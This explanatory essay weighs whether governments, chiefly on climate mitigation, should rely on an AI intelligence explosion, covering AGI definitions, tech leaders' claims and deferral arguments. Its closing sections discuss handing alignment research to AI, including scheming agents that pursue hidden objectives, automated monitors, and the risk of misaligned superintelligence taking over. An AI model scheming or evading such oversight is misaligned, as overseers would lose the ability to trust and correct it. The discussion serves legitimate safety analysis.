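# Whether policy should depend on an intelligence explosion arriving in time

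## What an intelligence explosion is and how a policy could depend on one

A government might have to decide in 2026 how much to spend on mitigation, which means cutting greenhouse gas emissions. Much of the money would buy things that last for decades, such as power lines, heat pumps and replacements for coal plants. Some of the experts it consults expect AI to transform science within a few years. If they are right, clean energy may become far cheaper while the government is still paying for today's equipment. But if the government holds back and they are wrong, it will have lost years of emissions cuts.

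These experts are referring to an intelligence explosion, in which AI doing AI research speeds up AI progress so sharply that years of advances happen in months or less. None has happened so far. The same choice comes up with other problems that are slow and expensive to fix by ordinary means, such as public debt and pensions, but emissions are the clearest example.

### AGI and superintelligence

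"Intelligence explosion" refers to the speed of AI progress, rather than to a level of ability such as artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI is AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people, though definitions vary. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), defines it as a system at roughly the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) sets a higher threshold, requiring AI to outperform 90% of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn et al., 2025) requires AI to match or exceed humans at most economically useful cognitive work.

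These differences matter to the government with the climate budget. The median person cannot design a better solar cell, so a machine that only just met the DeepMind definition might change office work a lot but energy research only a little. It would probably help energy research more than this suggests, since, as Genewein and colleagues note, the first AGI will already be superhuman at many tasks. Anyone who gives the government a date for AGI should still say which definition of AGI they are using.

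Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best human experts in nearly every field. DeepMind again has its own demanding definition, under which a superintelligence would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spent ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and would finish perhaps ten times sooner. A system such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, does not qualify because it is superhuman in only one domain. An intelligence explosion is one route from AGI to superintelligence. Steady growth in computing power is another, so superintelligence could arrive without an explosion. An explosion could also stall before reaching superintelligence.

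### The feedback loop

The loop starts inside AI companies. Their researchers write code, run experiments and decide what to try next, and AI systems take over a growing share of that work. A company's research workforce then consists of its people plus as many copies of the AI as its computers can run. This larger workforce finds better training methods and more efficient software, which make the next AI more capable and cheaper to run. The company puts that AI to work on research, and the cycle repeats with a stronger workforce.

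*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) considers AI that has reached expert level at AI research and costs about as much to run as today's systems. It estimates that a single leading developer's computers could then run the equivalent of at least several million top researchers, where such companies now employ thousands. The paper focuses on software because a company can use an improved program almost immediately, while better chips take years of manufacturing and construction.

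Many technologies help to make their own successors without setting off explosive progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the photocopier. The Xerox 914, released in 1959, saved researchers trips to the library, and it presumably helped Xerox's own staff design the next copier a little sooner. That feedback loop died out almost at once because copiers contribute so little to their own design, whereas AI could in principle do nearly all the work of designing its successors.

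Even that does not guarantee an explosion. The first generation of automated researchers might double the performance of their successors, the next generation might manage only a factor of 1.5, and progress would then slow from the moment it began. For the acceleration to last, each doubling of research effort has to yield at least a doubling of performance, many times over. Chan and colleagues express the balance as a number, r, the returns to research effort:

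- If r is greater than 1, the growing workforce outruns diminishing returns and progress speeds up.
- If r equals 1, the two cancel and progress continues at the same rate.
- If r is less than 1, progress fades.

The data on r are thin, and an r above 1 would not settle whether an intelligence explosion would happen. A shortage of computing power for experiments or of data for training could still limit progress. Some research tasks may be hard to automate and hold up all the others. Training a leading model can take three months or more, and a larger workforce would not obviously shorten that time.

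No such loop can run forever. If a quantity's growth rate rises as the quantity grows, the mathematics gives infinite growth in a finite time, which is where the term "singularity" comes from. Genewein and colleagues point out that in finite physical systems, limits normally make growth level off into an S-curve well before then. Nobody knows at what point automated AI research would level off. If it did so early, the government might be left with cheaper software and no new energy technology.

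### Good's argument and his condition

Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that thinking machines, once they existed, would soon outstrip human powers (Muehlhauser, *AI Risk & Opportunity*, 2012). The best-known version of the idea comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make".

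A machine that beats people at every intellectual task would also beat them at designing machines. This reasoning is hard to fault, but it doesn't establish how much better each new machine would be or how long each round of design would take. A government setting a budget needs to know both.

Good also attached the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The film-maker Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that people who quote Good often leave this condition out. On this wording, people would need the machine to tell them how to control it. Researchers today would say that the machine must be aligned, meaning that it reliably pursues what its developers and society intend. A government that counts on an intelligence explosion to deal with emissions is also counting on the machine to meet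 this condition.

Good himself was counting on an intelligence explosion. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962), he had expected the machines to take on the hardest problems in science, with medicine advancing by "giant strides every month". He also expected them to cause overpopulation once they had eliminated disease, and unemployment once they had designed efficient robots, so they would have to give political and economic advice to compensate.

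By 1998, Good had changed his mind. In biographical notes he wrote that year for an award, he said he now suspected that "survival" in his opening sentence should be replaced with "extinction". He thought international competition would stop people from preventing a takeover by the machines. Barrat found the notes among papers a friend had kept.

### Four ways a policy can treat an intelligence explosion

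The government could cut its mitigation budget because it expects future AI to deal with emissions, perhaps through cheap fusion power or cheap carbon removal (taking carbon dioxide out of the air and storing it durably). This is reliance, which means doing less about a problem now because future AI is expected to solve it. The cut would add emissions to the atmosphere even if the AI never arrived.

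Deferral is narrower. The government keeps replacing coal plants and building power lines, but it leaves a particular task, such as screening battery materials, until better AI can do it. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue for this using the example of drug discovery. If AI is about to speed up the search for drugs dramatically, more spending on manual searches today makes a difference only until that AI arrives, because its results will then far exceed the earlier ones. They reject this reasoning for opportunities that close early and for work with long lead times, such as treaties and new institutions, which can take years to negotiate and which superintelligence might not speed up much. By that test, it is reasonable to defer the battery search but not an international emissions agreement. Deferral can also become reliance if next decade's emissions cuts depend on the new battery, since delaying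 the search would then delay the cuts.

A government can instead leave its mitigation budget alone and write a contingency plan to use only if an intelligence explosion happens. The plan might reserve sites for pilot plants, draft a faster permit process, and name the officials who would judge AI-designed proposals. It needs a trigger, an observable development that everyone has agreed in advance will set off a review. To mark the start of an explosion, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest the point at which AI has automated half the labour of machine-learning researchers. Chan and colleagues argue that governments have to prepare before an explosion, because progress during one would outpace normal policymaking.

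The government can also ignore the possibility and base its budget on the technology it has and the ordinary improvements it expects. Officials who do this don't necessarily think an intelligence explosion is unlikely. They may leave it out because nobody can tell them how it would affect the price of steel or electricity, and they think a budget shouldn't include effects they can't estimate.

One way to distinguish these policies is by their effect on emissions over the next few years. Disregard and preparation leave the planned emissions cuts unchanged, as does deferral if the government chooses well which tasks to defer. Reliance leads to higher emissions.

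### What "in time" requires

An AI solution comes in time if people can find it, build it and use it before the harm becomes irreversible or much more expensive to repair. Three periods have to fit before that deadline: the wait until sufficiently capable AI arrives, the time the AI needs to discover a solution, and the time people need to deploy it.

arrival + discovery + deployment ≤ time left before the deadline

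As an invented example, suppose the AI arrives in 2031, a workable design for cheap carbon removal follows in 2035, and building enough plants takes 15 years. The work would finish in 2050, five years after a 2045 deadline. If the AI arrived in 2028 instead, the work would finish in 2047, which is still too late. If the AI arrived in 2031 but construction took nine years, the work would finish in 2044 and meet the deadline. Arguments about AI and climate tend to focus on when the AI will arrive, but in this example the construction time decides whether the deadline is met.

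Arrival is certainly hard to predict. In his 1962 essay Good guessed 1978.

Discovery is a separate step because an intelligence explosion directly improves AI, not other technologies such as power stations. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that AI able to match human researchers would probably bring a century's worth of technological progress within a decade, possibly after a lag of a few years. They expect uneven gains, with mathematics and simulation advancing fastest and fields that need slow or expensive experiments advancing more slowly. Chan and colleagues are more cautious, writing that even AI that is superhuman in every domain may not speed up technological progress much, because experiments, new supply chains and regulation take time.

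Deployment also depends on construction and law. According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, a new power plant or high-tech factory takes about one to three years to build, excluding permit delays, though Tesla's Shanghai factory took ten months. Replacing an energy system would mean building a great many such sites. Institutions can also be slow, even in an emergency. In the United States, a key meeting on emergency authorisation of the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine took place almost a month after the final trial results were announced. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect robots to shorten construction times eventually, but only gradually at first, because people would have to help build the first sophisticated robots.

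Any of the three intervals might also never end. AI progress could level off. People could refuse to let the plants be built near them. A suitable solution might not exist. Genewein and colleagues say that even superintelligence would not be omnipotent, and they list restoring the climate to its pre-industrial state as one thing it might not be able to do.

The deadline needs as much care as the intervals. Emissions have several deadlines, because warming builds up with each year's output and different kinds of damage set in at different points. Carbon removal in 2060 might lower temperatures, but it would not restore a species that had died out in 2045. A government that says AI will arrive in time therefore has to specify which deadline it means.

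### Planning on AI and planning for it

People on every side of this debate say that governments should "plan" for advanced AI, but they use the word in two senses. A government can plan *on* an intelligence explosion, counting on AI to help solve a problem, as a climate plan might count on AI to deliver part of the emissions cuts. Reliance and deferral are both ways of doing this. A government can also plan *for* an intelligence explosion by making a contingency plan that sets out what to do when it comes, much as a city plans for an earthquake.

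Much of the policy writing that takes AGI seriously is of the second kind. Negele and colleagues call for a European preparedness plan. Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, write about planning for a geopolitical crisis caused by technology. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to prioritize measures that would avert strategic disaster whatever course AGI takes. None of this advice is a reason to spend less on mitigation. Readers who take it as support for relying on an intelligence explosion confuse the two senses, and so do critics who object to preparing for one because it may never come.

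The two kinds of plan also need different evidence. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare preparation to home insurance, which people have to buy before a fire starts. A small chance of fire is reason enough to buy insurance, and much of the preparation they have in mind costs little if an intelligence explosion never happens. Planning on AI requires stronger evidence. Before the government cancels the power lines, it needs to be fairly confident that the AI will arrive, remain under control, find something that works and leave time to build it.

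## The case for relying on AI to solve climate change

The public case for relying on AI comes mostly from current and former heads of technology companies, speaking on stage or on podcasts. Their remarks are short, and some promise much more than others do.

### What Schmidt, Altman and Huang said

Eric Schmidt, Google's chief executive from 2001 to 2011, spoke at a summit on AI and energy in Washington on 26 September 2024. According to ITPro's *'We're not going to hit the climate goals anyway'*, he said better battery materials and lower losses in power lines could limit data centres' consumption, but predicted that growth in AI's energy needs would exceed the savings. The interviewer asked whether the US could meet those needs and its climate goals. Schmidt replied that "we're not going to hit the climate goals anyway" because people are "not organized to do it". He acknowledged that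 AI's energy needs would be a problem, but said he would "rather bet on AI solving the problem than constraining it". The US goals at the time were a carbon-neutral power sector by 2035 and a net-zero economy by 2050, according to Business Insider's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt says we should go all in* (2024).

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had published an essay on the coming "Intelligence Age" three days before Schmidt spoke. In the passage that PC Gamer reprinted, he listed "fixing the climate" with founding a space colony and discovering all of physics, as triumphs that would come "incrementally" and "eventually become commonplace". The means would be "nearly-limitless intelligence and abundant energy". This is partly circular, because abundant energy, if clean, would already be most of a climate solution. Fox Business' *Open AI CEO says AI 'superintelligence' is coming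 sooner than you think* reported that Altman also wrote that superintelligence might arrive in "a few thousand days", or might take longer. Two to three thousand days from the essay would end between early 2030 and the end of 2032, but he gave no such estimate for fixing the climate.

Jensen Huang, then chief executive of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI companies depend on, told Ezra Klein of *The New York Times* that anyone who wanted to turn a corner on climate change should "lean into AI". In the interview, published on 23 September 2026 (Dina, *'Don't ship the product'*, 2026), Huang said there was "no question" that the world would use "a lot more fossil fuel" in four or five years' time, but that it had never been better prepared to move to sustainable energy in the decade ahead. Noah Gordon, who quotes these lines in *Could AI Fix Climate Change?* (Jacobin, 2026), points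 out that Huang mentioned solar, nuclear, fusion and hydro but didn't know which energy source would do the job.

Huang predicted that fossil fuel use would be higher in about four or five years, and only hoped that it would fall afterwards. According to the Spanish-language outlet Infobae, he called the use of fossil fuels unfortunate and compared AI to surgery, which has to hurt the patient first. He also complained that the United States had become so entangled in climate change and sustainable energy that it failed to plan enough power production. This complaint is the closest any of the three came to saying that climate policy should do less.

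### Leaders who claim only that AI will help

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, belongs in a different group. His October 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, sketches what a world with powerful AI might look like and presents the risks of AI as the obstacle to reaching it. His hopes for the climate, as Gordon quotes them, rest on carbon removal, clean energy technology and lab-grown meat. AI might improve all of these if all goes well, but a government could agree with every item without changing its mitigation budget.

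Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, is more confident, but he doesn't present AI as the only solution. ITPro reported that in March 2025 he called it "one of the main drivers" of climate solutions and said the energy it used would be very small compared with the savings. He can also sound as sweeping as Altman. He told a Stanford audience in 2026 that DeepMind's original plan was to solve intelligence and then "use it to solve everything else", according to McDowell (2026). But Lichtenberg (2026), in *Google’s Nobel-winning AI leader sees a ‘renaissance’ ahead*, reports that Hassabis expects a shakeout of 10 or 15 years before that renaissance, which would put it at about 2036 to 2041. A government that stopped cutting emissions because of that forecast would have at least a decade of extra emissions to deal with.

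Other supporters word their claims just as cautiously. Gordon cites the investor Reid Hoffman, who says AI "could help" people building fusion power, and the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who thinks it could improve the science of cooling the planet with reflective particles. He also cites a team of economists under Nicholas Stern at the London School of Economics, who see AI improving weather forecasts, wind and solar output, and alternative proteins.

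The US government contributed less to this debate. Energy Secretary Granholm described the shift to clean energy as "private sector-led, government-enabled", according to the Special Competitive Studies Project's *Memo to the President on AI & Energy* (2024), which lists lessons from the summit where Schmidt spoke. She was describing who builds clean power, not predicting what AI would do. The think tank went further and suggested that AI's demand for electricity could speed up that shift.

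### The speakers' interests

The executives among these speakers gain if society builds more AI. Nvidia took $89 billion of its $96.2 billion in revenue from data centres in the quarter to late July 2026, according to Observer's *Jensen Huang Resigns. Colette Kress Takes Over Nvidia Days Before Earnings* (2026), which also reports that Huang resigned on 12 November. Schmidt has a large stake in companies that build AI, the AI critic Gary Marcus writes in *Eric Schmidt’s Risky Bet on AI and Climate Change*, and he funds the think tank that hosted him, according to the newsletter Disconnect. Altman had an interest in one of the remedies as well as in AI. Fortune (2025) reported that in May 2025 he was chairman of the fusion company Helion and one of its main investors.

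The executives' commercial interest in AI does not make their claims false. It matters most when their word is the only evidence, as when Hassabis predicts the savings from models that DeepMind has yet to build, and much less when outsiders can check the claim. Stern's team, which Gordon describes as free of conflicts of interest, agrees with the executives that AI has real uses in energy.

### The argument in five premises

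A stronger argument than any one of them gave can be put together from their remarks:

1. Countries will miss their climate targets whatever happens to AI.
2. AI's own emissions are small beside the emissions it could save.
3. Data centres pay for new clean power.
4. Faster science lowers the cost of every later remedy.
5. Slowing AI delays all of these benefits.

The conclusion would be that society should build AI as fast as it can and worry less about cutting emissions in the meantime. The argument is attractive because it doesn't depend on superintelligence. Ordinary progress in AI would support it somewhat, and an intelligence explosion would make the fourth and fifth premises much stronger.

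### Missed targets and further cuts

Good evidence supports the first premise, at least for the target of limiting warming to 1.5°C above pre-industrial levels. According to the summary in *1.5C Here We Come* (DSHR's Blog, 2024), the UN's Emissions Gap Report for 2024 found that emissions at the 2023 rate would use up what the target allows in less than four years. At that rate, the allowance runs out before the end of 2027. Countries' pledges also fall short of the goals they agreed in Paris in 2015.

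In *Net Zero Won't Fix Climate Change. Technology Will*, Aziz (2026) also questions what difference European sacrifice can make given the growth in China's electricity demand. The world has already warmed by about 1.4°C, and the International Energy Agency expects China's annual demand to rise by about 2,600 terawatt-hours by 2030, roughly as much as the European Union uses in a year.

Each tonne of carbon dioxide that Europe cuts makes the same difference as it would if China's demand were flat, because warming depends on the total amount in the air. European cuts therefore help even though Aziz's figures show that Europe can't solve the problem alone. Those figures are a good reason to want technology that China and India would choose for themselves.

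Missing the 1.5°C target doesn't make further emissions cuts pointless. The target is a limit that governments agreed on, and the world doesn't jump from no damage to total damage when it crosses that line. As an illustration, if damage grew with the square of warming, holding warming to 1.9°C instead of 2.0°C would avoid 0.39 units of damage (4.00 minus 3.61). Holding it to 2.9°C instead of 3.0°C would avoid 0.59 units (9.00 minus 8.41). On this assumption, preventing a tenth of a degree of warming avoids about 50% more damage in the hotter world, so further cuts become more valuable after a missed target. If damage rose in a straight line, their value would stay the same.

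Missing a climate target would strengthen the case for relying on AI only if damage levelled off beyond that target. Damage can level off for a single loss, such as a reef that has already died, but emissions have several deadlines, and a government that has missed the first must still meet the later ones.

Schmidt's reason for expecting failure also weakens his bet, because people who aren't organised enough to use the remedies they have may not be organised enough to use the ones AI finds. His best reply is that a cheap enough remedy needs little organisation, because people adopt it to save money. He did say firms would pursue efficiency to avoid large power bills. But wind and solar plants are already generally cheaper to build than new gas or coal plants, as Infobae notes in its report on Huang, and Huang still expects fossil fuel use to grow. AI would have to make clean energy much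 cheaper, or remove whatever else is holding it back.

### AI's emissions and the power it pays for

The second premise sets current emissions against savings that may come later. Hassabis defends it by pointing out that a company trains a model once and can then run it cheaply and widely. That is true of any one model, but companies keep training new ones, and low running costs encourage more use. Morgan Stanley estimates, according to ITPro's report on Schmidt, that data centres will produce 2.5 billion tons of carbon through 2030, about three times what they would without generative AI.

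The savings could well be larger than that. If they are, AI is a good investment for the climate, and a government should want more of it. But a better heat pump designed by an AI model saves nothing until a factory makes it and a household installs it, and mitigation budgets help pay for the installation.

Financial commitments provide some evidence for the third premise, clean power. Smith (2025), in *Ex-Google CEO says superintelligence is tech's holy grail*, describes Microsoft's 20-year agreement to buy power from the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which closed in 2019 and has a target restart date of 2028. Altman has backed a fusion pilot plant planned for the same year. Buyers like these can become the first large customers for an unproven technology, which may need them before its costs can fall.

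A data centre that pays for a new solar farm and then uses all of its output adds as much demand as supply. Its purchase cuts emissions elsewhere only if it also provides something others can use, such as spare power or a cheaper design for the next buyer. The solar farm might also have been built anyway, since renewables were already the fastest-growing source of electricity before the generative AI boom. Some AI spending also goes to fossil fuels. Business Insider reported in 2024 that AI's demand for power had pushed some executives towards fossil fuels, and Huang says it will do the same over the next few years.

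The Special Competitive Studies Project's optimism was conditional on the country being "proactive" in reshaping its energy infrastructure. Elsayed-Ali's February 2025 commentary in Project Syndicate suggests what this could involve. Governments would make the owners of large data centres disclose the emissions from the electricity they actually use, tax those emissions, and consider requiring new sites to include renewable power. Rules like these would make the third premise much more likely to be true. They would also constrain AI companies, so anyone who uses the premise to argue against every constraint is opposing rules that would help make it true.

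### Faster science and slower AI

Hassabis gives the most detailed reasons for the fourth premise. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), he describes "root node" problems, whose solutions open up new branches of research, and counts fusion and material design among them. His main example is DeepMind's protein model AlphaFold, which learned from about 150,000 protein structures that biologists had spent three or four decades working out. DeepMind then used it to predict the structures of 200 million proteins in a year.

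He looks for three features in a problem before applying AI to it: an enormous number of possible answers, enough data or a good simulator to learn from, and a clear measure of success. A search for battery materials has all three. Choosing the route of a new power line lacks a clear measure of success, because the landowners, the utility and the bird charity want different things. "Every later remedy" is therefore too strong, since AI may make batteries far cheaper but barely change the cost of power lines.

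The remedies also differ in whether they can undo past emissions. Suppose a government planned to close a coal plant in 2028 but keeps it open until fusion power arrives in 2040. Fusion will prevent the plant's emissions from 2040 onwards, but only carbon removal can take the previous twelve years of carbon dioxide out of the air. Better batteries and lab-grown meat, like fusion, can only prevent future emissions.

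Reflective particles can mask the warming for a time. Aziz gives the example of Mount Pinatubo, a volcano whose 1991 eruption cooled the world by about half a degree on average over the next fifteen months. The cooling was temporary, so people would have to keep adding particles to maintain it. Most of the technologies that AI leaders mention would make future cuts cheaper. Far fewer would deal with past emissions, which is what a government that cuts less now needs.

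In September 2025, Altman gave an argument for the fifth premise. He wrote that with 10 gigawatts of computing power, AI might work out how to cure cancer or how to tutor every student on earth, and that a shortage would force society to choose (reprinted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Sam Altman* (2025)). His point about scarcity is fair, but neither example concerns climate change, and more computing power would help the climate only if someone chose to use it that way.

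Marcus argued in 2024 that most of the power used by AI was going to the wrong kind. Generative models couldn't reason reliably, he said, while specialised systems that might help with the climate got little of the money. His claim about reasoning now looks much weaker. Hassabis reports that a version of DeepMind's general-purpose Gemini model has since reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Slowing general AI today could therefore plausibly slow energy research too.

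Some constraints would slow that research more than others. A tax on data centres' emissions would make dirty power more expensive but leave companies free to buy clean power. A limit on training large models would affect science more directly. Even then, a rule that held AI back by a year would delay its benefits by roughly a year, and by less where construction takes longest. Some delays are also worth having. Huang doubted that AI companies were under pressure to release untested products, but he told Klein that if they really can't contain their experiments, "we have to shut the labs down".

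### Not constraining AI and cutting less

Suppose the first premise holds for the 1.5°C target and the other four are true as well. The government with the climate budget still has two separate decisions to make, namely how freely companies may build AI and how much to spend on mitigation. That gives it four options:

| | Keep cutting emissions | Cut less |
|---|---|---|
| **Let companies build AI freely** | AI's benefits and a smaller problem for it to solve | AI's benefits and a larger problem for it to solve |
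| **Constrain AI** | Slower benefits and a smaller problem | Slower benefits and a larger problem |

Schmidt's bet compares the top row with the bottom row, and so does Disconnect's hostile paraphrase, in which the world either misses its targets without AI or emits even more but has AI to help. The last four premises are reasons to prefer the top row, but they don't help the government choose between the columns. The first premise doesn't either, because further cuts are still worth making after a target is missed. The five premises therefore support leaving AI unconstrained, but not doing less mitigation.

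To reach the second, a supporter of reliance has to add a premise. One candidate is that money spent on mitigation now will be largely wasted, because AI will soon do the same job for much less. This argument is serious and could be right, but it works only if AI deals with the extra emissions in time. According to Smith, Schmidt himself said in July 2025 that "we don't know what AI will deliver".

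Another possible argument is that mitigation slows AI development. This is the better reading of Huang's complaint about American energy planning. If climate rules keep power plants from opening and AI companies can't get electricity, then cutting emissions competes with building AI. Schmidt agrees that electricity, rather than chips, is AI's natural limit.

The conflict is real in some places, but most of a climate budget has little to do with data centres, which used 2 to 4% of the electricity in the United States, the European Union and China when Elsayed-Ali wrote, though that share is growing. If a data centre needs a coal plant to stay open for three more years, that may be a reason to delay closing the plant, and perhaps to make the data centre's owner pay for the emissions, but not to stop replacing gas boilers in another region. Some mitigation spending even helps AI, since the power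 lines in the government's climate budget are among the things data centres need most. Costa Samaras, a speaker at the summit where Schmidt made his bet, wanted the country to make rebuilding the grid a national priority, as the interstate highways once were.

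## The case for leaving problems to a later superintelligence

Some people who expect superintelligence think that work done now on nearly any problem, not only on mitigation, will turn out to be wasted. MacAskill and Moorhouse set out the reasoning in order to answer it, as an objection that a sceptic could raise to their own call for wider preparation:

1. Superintelligence will turn out to be either catastrophically misaligned or aligned.
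2. If it is misaligned, it will take over, and work on other problems will have been pointless.
3. If it is aligned, people can use it to solve their other problems.
4. Alignment is therefore the only problem that needs work now.

Forethought, the research organisation behind the paper, calls this the "all or nothing" view. It appeals partly because it doesn't require estimating probabilities. If work on emissions is wasted whether or not superintelligence is aligned, a government can stop funding it without judging which outcome is more likely. But this reasoning works only if those two cases cover everything that could happen.

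### The missing cases

"Aligned or misaligned" may cover every superintelligence, but the government also has to plan for the years without one. If an aligned one doesn't arrive until 2060, it will have to deal with 34 years of emissions that the government could have cut. If none ever arrives, a government that waited for one will have neglected the problem.

A superintelligence could also be aligned but controlled by people who don't use it well. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that a power-seeking group could use AI of some intermediate ability to take over a country or an AI company. That group would then control the later superintelligence, so nobody else could use it to restore the balance of power. Even without a takeover, leaders might follow only the advice they like. For example, a government might refuse to pay for carbon removal even if a superintelligence designed a cheap method.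 Procurement rules might also keep officials from using the best systems. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that governments can already consult impartial experts, yet choose advisers largely for loyalty and personal acquaintance.

The second premise is also a little too strong. Closing a coal plant in 2027 gives the people nearby cleaner air in 2028, even if a misaligned AI takes over in 2040. But most of the climate benefit would come after 2040, so the premise is close to right for mitigation.

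The government does need to estimate how likely each outcome is once the analysis includes the cases it left out, in which superintelligence never comes, comes late, or is controlled by the wrong people. Emissions cuts made now keep their full value in the first case and much of it in the other two.

### Where waiting makes sense

MacAskill and Moorhouse think it is often right to leave problems to later AI. One example is searching for drugs manually when AI would soon overtake the effort. They also see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology, which they expect to arrive late in any burst of technological progress, although they would like a few people to build up expertise in it.

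The drug example works because it concerns the search for candidate drugs, not testing them on patients. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves list drug development among the fields that slow experiments would hold back. A health ministry that expected AI to produce thousands of promising drugs in 2032 might sensibly cut its search budget in 2027, but it would be foolish to cut its capacity to run trials, because it would soon need more.

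### Where waiting fails

Some problems arrive before the AI that could solve them. AI that can flood public debate with persuasive falsehoods might come before AI that can help govern such systems, and attempts by people to seize power might also come early. Sometimes the remedy is to delay the problem. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest an international agreement not to send settlement probes beyond the Solar System, at least for a time, so that people could consult superintelligence before deciding how to govern space. Even this deferral would require somebody to negotiate the agreement first.

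Other problems arrive late but have to be dealt with early, because the opportunity to influence them closes. Countries are now setting laws and norms on autonomous weapons that could affect how large a drone army each country builds later. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect major new agreements on outer space by around 2027. The last significant one has lasted nearly 60 years almost unchanged, so a bad precedent could last long after superintelligence arrives.

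Time lags are a further obstacle, and MacAskill and Moorhouse see them in people as well as in treaties and institutions. If humans stay in charge, they will make enormous decisions using whatever they have learned beforehand. Political terms last for years, and replacing a chief executive can take months or longer, so the people in office when superintelligence arrives may be ones whom voters and company boards chose well before it.

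The last condition concerns agreements that are possible only while nobody knows who will hold power. Suppose the United States and China are racing to build superintelligence, and one of them thinks it has a 20% chance of winning and controlling everything. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that it would prefer a guaranteed fifth to that gamble, and that its rival would likewise prefer a guaranteed four-fifths to an 80% chance of the whole. This makes sense if the first part of an enormous gain is worth far more to a country than the last part. Both could therefore gain by agreeing to share before the race is decided. Afterwards, the winner would have no selfish reason to give anything up.

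It would also be strong enough to break its promise. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that such a commitment is very hard to make credible, which makes this the least practical of their conditions.

Even when superintelligence will solve most of a problem, early work can affect how soon it helps and whom it helps. People can collect the data it will need, change rules that would stop government offices from using it, or set standards for how an AI adviser should behave. In a period of very fast progress, a head start of a few months could matter a lot.

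### Climate change and autonomous weapons

The same conditions can be applied to the government's emissions problem and to the effort to limit autonomous weapons:

| Condition | Climate change | Limits on autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
| The problem comes early | Warming is already doing damage, and each year's emissions add to it | Countries can build drone armies with AI far short of superintelligence |
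| The opportunity closes | A coal plant approved in 2027 may run for decades | Norms set now may last into an intelligence explosion |
| The work takes years | Power lines need permits and construction | Countries have to negotiate a treaty and then ratify it |
| Agreement is easier before anyone has won | Countries could agree to share carbon-removal technology before one of them owns it | Countries could accept limits before one of them has the best drones |

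Both problems meet all four conditions, but the harm from waiting grows differently in each. Harm from emissions accumulates every year, so any delay adds to it. Delay on weapons may do little harm for a while, then much more once countries have settled on permissive rules and built their arsenals around them.

Both problems also contain tasks that can wait. The search for a better carbon-absorbing material, like the search for battery materials, could be left to later AI. Negotiators could also leave some of the methods for checking a weapons treaty to later AI, since MacAskill and Moorhouse expect new surveillance technology to make agreements easier to verify without exposing private information. They would then have to agree now on a treaty clause that lets inspectors adopt new methods. The government therefore has to ask whether each task in its budget can wait for superintelligence,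 rather than whether climate change as a whole can.

### Leaving alignment itself to AI

The argument for deferral doesn't apply to alignment, because people have to align a superintelligence before they can safely use it. Many alignment researchers still hope to leave much of this work to AI too.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes, and then criticises, a plan to hand alignment research over to AI in stages. People first build AI agents that can run alignment experiments, and confirm that these agents are not scheming, which means pursuing a hidden objective. The agents then help people to align and test a slightly more capable generation. If the tests go well, that generation helps with the next one, and people hand over more of the research each time. As long as each step is small, each generation should be capable of the work needed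 to align the next. People would have to align only the first generation largely by themselves.

The main reason for the plan is that safety research will fall behind if AI speeds up the work of making AI more capable while safety research still depends on people, who are slow and few. Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), calls this a recipe for disaster unless the alignment problem needs little work. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that they already have far too few researchers to pursue all their promising research directions.

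The plan also gives people an easier target. An AI that does alignment research as well as the best human experts should be no harder to build than an aligned superintelligence, Carlsmith argues, and is probably much easier. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, likewise calls building a trusted AI alignment researcher a "much easier" challenge, according to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*

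AI companies have already begun handing over their research to AI agents. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) reports that AI agents led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Automated monitors at the company flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agents' work each week, and people review about 50 of them. People still set the broad research directions and approve new releases.

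### The circularity objection

The obvious objection is that people need an aligned AI before they can trust it to do alignment research. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, writes that fully automating this research "seems a contradiction in terms". Building the automated researcher is itself alignment work, and it would be the last that people did, so nobody would be left to correct their mistakes. Conitzer is happy for AI to help with the research. He thinks an automated process is better than nothing if companies will let AI improve itself anyway, but he calls relying on it to keep people safe a "Hail Mary".

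Supporters reply that the first AI doesn't have to be perfect. *Could We Automate AI Alignment Research?* describes the same chicken-and-egg problem and proposes starting with an imperfect solution and improving it in rounds. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* develops this idea, arguing that the first AIs need only be aligned, wise and competent enough to make their successors more so. On this view, the remaining flaws would shrink with each generation, but AIs that started below that threshold would produce worse successors.

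This is a good reply to the claim that the plan is contradictory, but people still have to know that the first AIs are good enough for the plan to work. Redwood Research gives the AIs a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with perhaps a month's lead over rivals, but only from a good start. Its post mostly assumes that somebody has already dealt with scheming. Redwood also warns that a rushed handover would carry huge risks and that more time would be much better.

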